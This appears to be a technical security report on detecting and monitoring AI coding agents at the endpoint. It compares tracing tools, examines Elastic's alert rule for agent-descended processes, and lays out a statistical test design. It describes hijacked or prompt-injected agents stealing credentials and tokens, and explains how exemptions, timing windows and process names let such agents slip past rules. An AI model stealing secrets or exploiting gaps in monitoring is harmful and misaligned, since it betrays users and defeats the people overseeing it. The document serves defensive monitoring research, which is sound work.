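Sysdig's new fields let events from the hook and from the kernel carry the same session identifier, so an analyst can compare the command an agent declared with the programs and file accesses that followed. This comparison could expose a tampered MCP server that reads a password during a harmless-looking call. The fields don't include the user's request. The closest field is the session's title, which the sensor reads from the transcript.

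AgentSight, the system by Zheng and colleagues, does capture the request. It attaches probes to the agent's encryption library and reads the unencrypted messages to and from the model. It then looks for three signs that a reply led to a system call: the process descends from the agent, the call follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or a file name, address or command from the reply appears in the call. A second language model then judges whether the actions fit the task.

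In the staged theft of `/etc/passwd`, AgentSight merged 521 events into 37. The second model gave the sequence a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal. This is one successful detection, and Zheng and colleagues did not run harmless sessions to count false alarms. The second model may read the attacker's text, so hidden instructions could mislead it too. The researchers don't report testing this.

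AgentSight and Agent-Warden recover different information:

| | AgentSight | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|
| Captures the user's request | yes | no |
| How it links events | ancestry, timing and matching text | ancestry and marks on files |
| Follows a file to an unrelated program | not described | yes |
| Security-related test | one prompt injection | one file chain, repeated 120 times |
| Average slowdown | 0.4% to 4.9% on three coding tasks | 0.2% to 3.5% on a synthetic workload |

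The slowdowns were measured on different workloads and machines, so they don't show which tool is faster. Both slowdowns are small enough that they are unlikely to prevent the tools' use. Cui and colleagues consider the tools complementary. For a background job, Agent-Warden could supply the missing link to the agent, while AgentSight could show whether the user had asked for the job. Nobody appears to have tested them together.

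### Should an alert below an agent count for more?

Once a team knows that an alert comes from an agent's process, it has to decide whether to treat the alert as more serious. *Elastic Defend Alert from GenAI Utility or Descendant* (Elastic, 2026) treats such alerts as more serious. This rule looks for alerts from Elastic's endpoint software on programs descended from an AI tool, then issues a new alert with critical severity and a risk score of 99. In the February 2026 version, any single alert triggered the rule unless it came from one of four excluded detections, all of which concerned AI tools or code editors.

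In the version dated November 25, 2026, Elastic (2026) required at least two different detections below the same AI process and increased the number of ignored detections from four to nine. Some of the new exclusions cover general behaviour, such as a program pausing in a suspicious location, which suggests that harmless agents had been triggering them. Elastic still rates the rule's severity as critical, but labels its noise as medium.

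Elastic warns that builds, package installations and approved scripts can still set off the rule. Codex's attempt to download Python, for example, triggered two Sophos rules three seconds apart. If Elastic's software had equivalent detections, this harmless task would have raised a critical alert.

The rule would not raise an alert if a hijacked agent stole a key but triggered only one detection. It would also miss an attack whose two detections came an hour apart, because it runs every five minutes and covers only the previous nine minutes.

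The rule also identifies most agents by program name. It lists `gemini-cli`, but Gemini CLI runs under the name `node`. The rule matches `node` only when the command line contains OpenClaw or one of two related names, so alerts on Gemini CLI's descendant processes probably keep their original severity.

Published counts give little reason to think that an alert caused by an agent is more likely to be an attack than any other alert. Intezer classed most of its AI-related alerts as noise. Sophos reviewed a year of customer cases and found 86 with an AI label. Of these, 34 involved hostile AI activity, 25 came from harmless developer tools setting off behavioural detections, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. The 34 hostile cases did not necessarily involve a customer's own agent, so the review doesn't show what share of agent alerts are attacks.

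A hijacked agent can do damage within seconds, which is a reason to respond quickly to alerts about stolen credentials or new tunnels. This speed is the better argument for a higher severity, but it doesn't justify treating any two different alerts as critical.

### What does a hijacked agent gain from an exemption?

A team that receives too many of these alerts may instead exempt its known agents. Elastic describes a Cursor session in which the agent tried to export decrypted entries from a Mac's keychain and filter them for credentials to MCP servers and Linear, a project-management service. Endpoint software blocked the export. Elastic doesn't establish whether a developer had asked for it, but an exemption for every process descended from Cursor would have allowed it either way.

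How much a hijacked agent gains depends on the form of the exemption:

| What the team exempts | What a hijacked agent can do without an alert from that rule |
|---|---|
| every program below the agent | run any command the rule would otherwise catch |
| only the agent runtime's process | use the built-in file and web tools, but not shell commands |
| one command below the agent | run that command for a different purpose |
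| uploads from the agent to one service | send stolen data to an attacker's account on that service |

Checking the agent's identity more carefully doesn't solve this problem. A team that exempts a program by name alone also exempts malware that uses the same name. Elastic's rule for Cowork's virtual machine avoids this by exempting Claude Desktop only at its usual installation path. If an update moves the program, Elastic advises teams to correct the path rather than exempt the name. The path check excludes malware that only copies the name, but the exemption still covers a genuine agent that has been hijacked or that an intruder has started.

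Even a single exempt command can be useful to an attacker. On the developer's Mac, one of Elastic's rules recorded a command that printed Claude Code's login token from the keychain. Elastic notes this is documented, normal behaviour, so a team might reasonably exempt it. A hijacked agent could run the same command to steal the token, and the team would depend on another rule to catch the token being uploaded.

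## How can transfer be tested?

A direct test would compare how often each rule fires when a person, a script and an agent do the same work on identical machines. A few hundred simulated attacks in a laboratory can give a useful estimate of recall, the share of attacks that the rules detect. False alarms are harder to measure, because a rule that fires on one harmless session in a thousand may be too noisy for a large company. Ruling out that rate takes thousands of harmless sessions, and testing against stricter limits takes hundreds of thousands.

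Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, but two studies each provide part of the method. King and colleagues confirmed harmful effects in real agent sessions but did not record people or scripts doing the same tasks. Canale and Soulis compared synthetic agents with ordinary programs but did not simulate attacks.

### Freezing the rules

Before the first session, the team saves everything that affects an alert: the conditions, macros, lists, exceptions, thresholds and severities, and the version of the engine. Otherwise the rules may change during the test. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public repository of rules that many security products can translate into their own formats. Maintainers had changed the detection logic of 2,355 of its 4,204 rules at least once. About 31% of the changes that narrowed a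 rule only added a value to an existing list of exceptions. A saved copy of the condition without its lists would not show such a change.

Canale and Soulis had a useful safeguard against mixing versions. For each run, they recorded the Windows build, the version of the detector's source code, a fingerprint of the program file and the version of the detector's catalog. Their scoring script combined runs only if all four matched.

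The original engine should run live on the test machines. King and colleagues instead rewrote Falco's rules for recorded logs, so their results may not apply to Falco itself. Running the engine live also shows whether the sensor loses events when an agent starts dozens of programs within seconds.

The team then checks that each rule can fire at all. Falco's *event generator* has a `test` command that performs suspicious actions and checks whether a running copy of Falco detects them. If a rule does not fire in this test, its failure to fire in an agent session is not evidence about agents.

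### Why include a person and a script?

Each harmless task has a goal, a set of starting files and a check for completion, but no prescribed commands. The tasks might include repairing a failed build, finding out why an application can't reach its database, or uploading a test file to an approved server. All sessions start from the same copy of the machine, with the same user account and rights.

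The person and the script show how the rule performs without an agent. Suppose a rule fires on 5% of an agent's harmless sessions. The explanation depends on the other two rates, as these invented figures show:

| Person | Script | Agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | the rule was already noisy before agents arrived |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | the rule is noisy on automated work in general |
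| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | something specific to agents sets off the rule |

The agent's figure alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The same applies to recall. A rule that catches 40% of an agent's simulated thefts may have become much less effective, or it may never have caught more than 40% of anyone's thefts.

The script can be a program that an engineer writes for the task in advance, or one that replays the commands from an earlier agent session without the model or the agent runtime. If the replay also triggers the rule, the commands are probably the cause, and if it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be the runtime or its process tree. King and colleagues attributed the three noisiest rules in their test to Claude Code's own routine behaviour, and a replay outside Claude Code could have checked that explanation.

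An agent should not start the scripted sessions. Canale and Soulis used an AI coding agent to run their test bench, and in a first run their detector linked an MCP server from one test program to that coding agent. The link was correct, because the coding agent was an ancestor of the server, but it spoiled the experiment. They fixed this by starting every test program through a short-lived launcher, so that no living ancestor remained.

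### Where the harmful acts come from

The team must first define an effect for each harmful act, such as a fake key arriving at a collection server in the laboratory. It can then test the act in two ways.

In one version of the test, the person, the script and the agent run the same commands. A rule that ignores process ancestry and terminals should fire equally often for all three. Any difference shows that the rule depends on how the command was started, as with the terminal clause in one of Falco's shell rules. In the other, each uses its own method to achieve the same effect, which shows whether the rule covers the methods agents tend to use.

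Falco's event generator can supply many of the scripted acts. According to Falco's *Generating sample events*, one part of the tool performs various suspicious actions that the default rules detect. Falco recommends running it in a container because some actions change files in system directories such as `/bin` and `/etc`. Falco's *Halfway Through GSoC 2024* (2024) describes an addition that lets a team write its own acts as text files. Each file names the rule under test and lists the system calls to make, and the tool can run the steps in a new container.

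The ready-made actions are less useful for measuring recall because they are designed to trigger the default rules, so a high score on them mainly confirms that the rules are working. Measuring recall requires attacks that were not designed around the rules. The ACE corpus could supply some of these once King and colleagues release it, but the team would have to write the reverse shells and most of the privilege escalation attacks itself.

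Some of the acts should also be designed to avoid detection. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U cite work by Uetz and colleagues, who built variants of attacks to evade widely used rules and defeated nearly half of the rules in a live company network. The person, the script and the agent should all run the same variants. If a variant evades the rule in all three cases, the weakness is in the rule and has little to do with agents.

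Agents may refuse a harmful instruction or never read it, so some planned attacks never happen. In ACE, King and colleagues planted an attack in 2,822 sessions, but its effect was confirmed in only 1,358 (48%). At that rate, a team that needs 200 harmful agent sessions should plan for about 400 attempts. It should record refusals separately so that they aren't counted as attacks the rule missed.

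### Proof that the harm occurred

Evidence that each harmful effect occurred should come from a source other than the sensor under test. King and colleagues confirmed the effects of many attacks using system calls alone. That worked for comparing detectors on one set of recordings, but it can hide gaps in the sensor's coverage. Suppose 100 thefts succeed, the sensor records 80 of them, and a rule fires on 72. If the team counts only the recorded thefts, it calculates recall as 72 out of 80, or 90%, but the true recall is 72 out of 100, or 72%.

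To avoid this error, the team can put a different fake key in each session and check which keys reach the collection server. The team can then use the server's log to prove the theft and identify the session, even if the sensor recorded nothing.

The fake keys must also be in realistic places. In ACE, an automatic check rejected any attack code that referred to the usual locations of real credentials, such as `/root/.ssh/`. The check is a sensible precaution, but it means that a rule covering only those locations could never fire. On a disposable machine without real secrets, a team can safely put a fake key at the usual path.

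For network traffic, the team can use reserved test addresses, as in ACE. Connections to these addresses would normally fail, so the team can redirect them to its own server. Harmless tasks should also send files to these addresses. If only harmful tasks did, a rule that flags the addresses would seem to raise no false alarms, as happened in ACE. Rules that check domain names need a test domain instead, which the team can direct to the same server.

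Finally, an alert should count as a detection only if it concerns the harmful act. Otherwise, a rule that fires whenever an agent starts, as one did in ACE, would appear to have perfect recall.

### Which conditions should vary?

The result for one agent may not hold for another, so the test should vary the agent runtime, the model, the sandbox and the task, one at a time where possible. King and colleagues replaced both Claude Code and its model in their second set of recordings, so either change could explain a difference between the two sets.

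Three runtimes, two models, two sandbox settings and two blocking settings make 24 combinations. With 30 tasks and five repetitions of each, the agent alone needs 3,600 sessions. Running 150 different tasks once in each combination would also take 3,600 sessions, but it would give much better evidence about tasks outside the test.

Test sessions should also start at random times. One of Canale and Soulis's synthetic agents opened and closed its connection on a regular schedule, and their detector scanned on a different regular schedule, so whether it found the agent depended on how the two lined up. When they scanned at random intervals, they found the agent in 15 of 40 scans. Rules that run every few minutes and search a limited period could have a similar problem.

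Each task should run with blocking off and with blocking on. With blocking off, the team can observe the complete act and measure recall. With blocking on, it can see how the agent responds, since agents often try another method after a block, as Codex did on a machine that Sophos monitored. One harmless task may therefore produce several alerts, so the team should count both alerts and sessions. A hijacked agent may also switch to a method that no rule covers, so the team has to check whether the fake key still got out.

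When blocking is on, the definition of a harmful session must also change to include any session with an attempted theft, even if the block prevented it. If the team counted only sessions with a completed theft, the calculation of recall would leave out every successful block.

### Counting tasks as well as sessions

Twenty runs of one task provide less evidence than one run each of 20 different tasks. Bühler and colleagues found that repeated runs of a task tend to be similar. So if repairing a certain build triggers a rule once, it will probably do so again.

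A standard correction estimates how many independent sessions would give as much information as the data. With n sessions in total, m sessions per task and a correlation ρ between sessions of the same task, the effective number is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If a team runs 60 tasks 20 times each, for 1,200 sessions, and the correlation is 0.5, the effective number is 1,200 / 10.5, or about 114. If every session of a task gave the same result, the correlation would be 1 and the effective number would be 60.

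King and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole groups of sessions, with malicious sessions grouped by attack design and benign ones by server or built-in tool. The equivalent for a transfer test is to draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all sessions of each drawn task, and calculate the difference between the agent's and the person's rates. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an approximate confidence interval. Because each draw includes the agent's and the person's sessions for the same tasks, differences in difficulty between tasks partly cancel out.

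This resampling method fails if a rule never fires on the harmless work in the sample. Every resample then gives a rate of zero, so the interval contains only zero, even though the true rate may be higher. The team then needs an upper limit on the rate that allows for alarms it hasn't yet observed.

### Why a low false-positive rate may still be too high

Axelsson (2000) argued in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate limits how useful an intrusion detector can be. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare attacks are.

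Axelsson illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and the test finds 99 of them. It also gives false positives for 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999 people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

The same calculation works for detection rules. If a share p of sessions is harmful, and a rule has recall R and false-positive rate F, the share of its alarms that are real is pR / (pR + (1 − p)F). For illustration, we can assume that a company has 40,000 agent sessions a day and that one in 100,000 is harmful. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the harmful share.

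This company has a harmful session about every two and a half days. In the ACE test, the non-standard-port rule fired on 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of benign ones. At those rates, it would produce about 1,840 false alarms a day at this company and one true alarm about every 19 days, so about one alarm in 34,000 would be correct. In ACE's malicious and benign sessions, about 76% of the rule's alarms were correct, because more than half of those sessions were attacks.

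Now take a rule with 90% recall that misfires on one harmless session in 100,000. It would produce about 0.4 false alarms and 0.36 true alarms a day, so almost half of its alarms would be real. The difference between the rules remains large if attacks are more common than assumed:

| Assumed share of harmful sessions | Harmful sessions a day | Real alarms, port rule | Real alarms, precise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
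| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 0.3% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 0.03% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.003% | 47% |

Improving recall would hardly help the port rule. Even if it caught every attack, it would still produce about 1,840 false alarms a day.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that people still don't clearly understand what a low false alarm rate means. A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but at 40,000 sessions a day it produces 40 false alarms a day from a single rule. A company with 400 sessions a day would have one every two or three days, which may be acceptable.

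*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) recommends having human analysts sort through extra alerts rather than risk missing an attack. It does so despite reporting far more false positives than expected from a detector of malicious commands, which it attributes to the base-rate fallacy. Whether this is practical depends on the number of alerts. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, 1,840 false alarms take about 153 hours, a day's work for 19 people.

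The base rate is also a reason to report recall and the false-positive rate separately. In ACE, the language model Qwen3-80B had an AUROC of 0.835 when it received both kinds of evidence and examples of the same kinds of attack. On sessions with MCP servers, it caught 73.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 7.3%. When King and colleagues limited the false-positive rate to 5%, its recall fell to 0.7%, because many sessions had the same score and no threshold could separate them. Despite its good AUROC, the detector would be almost useless to a company that could not tolerate a false-positive rate above 5%.

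### How many sessions are enough?

If a rule's true false-positive rate is f per session, the chance that it fires in none of n independent harmless sessions is (1 − f)^n, or approximately e^(−fn). It falls to 5% when fn is about 3, so if the rule never fires in those sessions, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n.

For a rule without a false alarm in 1,225 harmless sessions, the number of benign sessions in ACE, the true rate could still be as high as 0.24%. At the assumed company, that means up to 98 false alarms a day:

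| Harmless sessions without an alarm | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Possible false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,225 | 0.24% | 98 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.4 |

These limits assume that the sessions are independent, so the team with 60 tasks and 1,200 sessions could not claim a limit of 0.25%. If all runs of the same task always gave the same result, its limit would be about 5%. After a single false alarm, the team would need about 470,000 sessions instead of 300,000 to show a rate below one in 100,000.

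People can't perform 300,000 test sessions, and a laboratory would struggle to invent enough different tasks for its agents. The assumed company has that many agent sessions in seven and a half days. It could run the frozen rules on them without blocking anything, and investigate every alert. About three of the sessions would be harmful at the assumed rate, too few to affect the estimate of false positives much, even if the rule missed them all. But developers often repeat the same kinds of task, so the company should group sessions by developer or project when it calculates the interval. Alerts from before it adopted agents can provide a rough comparison with human and scripted work.

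Canale and Soulis propose a similar field study for their own detector. The detector would run silently on a pilot group's computers for a few weeks and report only total counts, after the company had informed and consulted its employees.

Measuring recall requires fewer sessions. If a rule catches all of 30 independent attacks, its miss rate is probably below 10%, and if it catches all of 300, probably below 1%. Here too, 30 repetitions of the same upload command do not count as 30 independent attacks. The simple rule that found 10 of Canale and Soulis's 12 synthetic agents was tested on so few that the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 52% to 98%.

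Comparing an agent with a person takes more data than measuring either alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, a team needs about 200 independent attacks by the agent and 200 by the person. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% takes about 280 harmless sessions from each. Laboratory tests can therefore identify rules that perform much worse on agents, but detecting the smaller differences that matter in a large company requires field data.

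### Reaching a decision

The team should decide before the test how much worse a rule may perform on agents and still count as working unchanged. For example, it might accept a fall in recall of up to five percentage points and one extra false alarm a day. A rule passes only if the whole confidence interval for each measure stays within its limit. Finding no difference in a small test is not enough, because a small test can miss a real difference.

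A transfer test also has to check whether an alert still justifies the same response. Analysts can receive alerts from all three groups and follow their normal instructions to close the case, investigate it or isolate the machine. If they isolate machines where agents were doing requested work, the rule needs more context even though its condition matches correctly.

Exceptions need particular care because teams rarely remove them. In the SigmaHQ repository, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U estimate that 86.7% remain in force after three years. Of the exceptions based on a file path, 64.1% could match a program without special rights if an attacker gave it a suitable filename. A public repository receives reports from many organisations, so a single company's figures may differ.

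After adding an exception, the team should repeat the harmful acts, including one where another program imitates the exempt one and one where the real agent is hijacked. It should also set a date for reviewing the exception. It needs new harmless tasks to measure the remaining false alarms. Canale and Soulis changed their detector after it wrongly flagged a loop of `git` commands, and acknowledge that the loop was then no longer a fair test.

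A rule may also miss an agent's attack although the sensor recorded every event, for instance because the agent spread the steps over several processes. Such a rule needs a new condition, and the revised rule has to go through the test again. A rule that performs equally badly for the person, the script and the agent has a general problem that the team should fix for everyone. For the remaining rules, the results lead to one of five decisions:

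| Decision | Result of the test | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers unchanged | recall and false alarms stay within the agreed limits, and analysts respond appropriately | keep the rule and its severity |
| Needs an exception | recall holds, but a specific agent routine causes extra false alarms | exempt only that routine and repeat the test |
| Needs more context | the rule matches correctly, but the same event is common in harmless agent work | give analysts the user's request, the destination or the session log before they act |
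| Lacks coverage | the harm occurred, but the sensor did not record the events the rule needs | add a sensor or prevent the act another way |
| Untested | the harmful act never succeeded, or the confidence interval is too wide | leave the rule on, but don't rely on it to catch agents |
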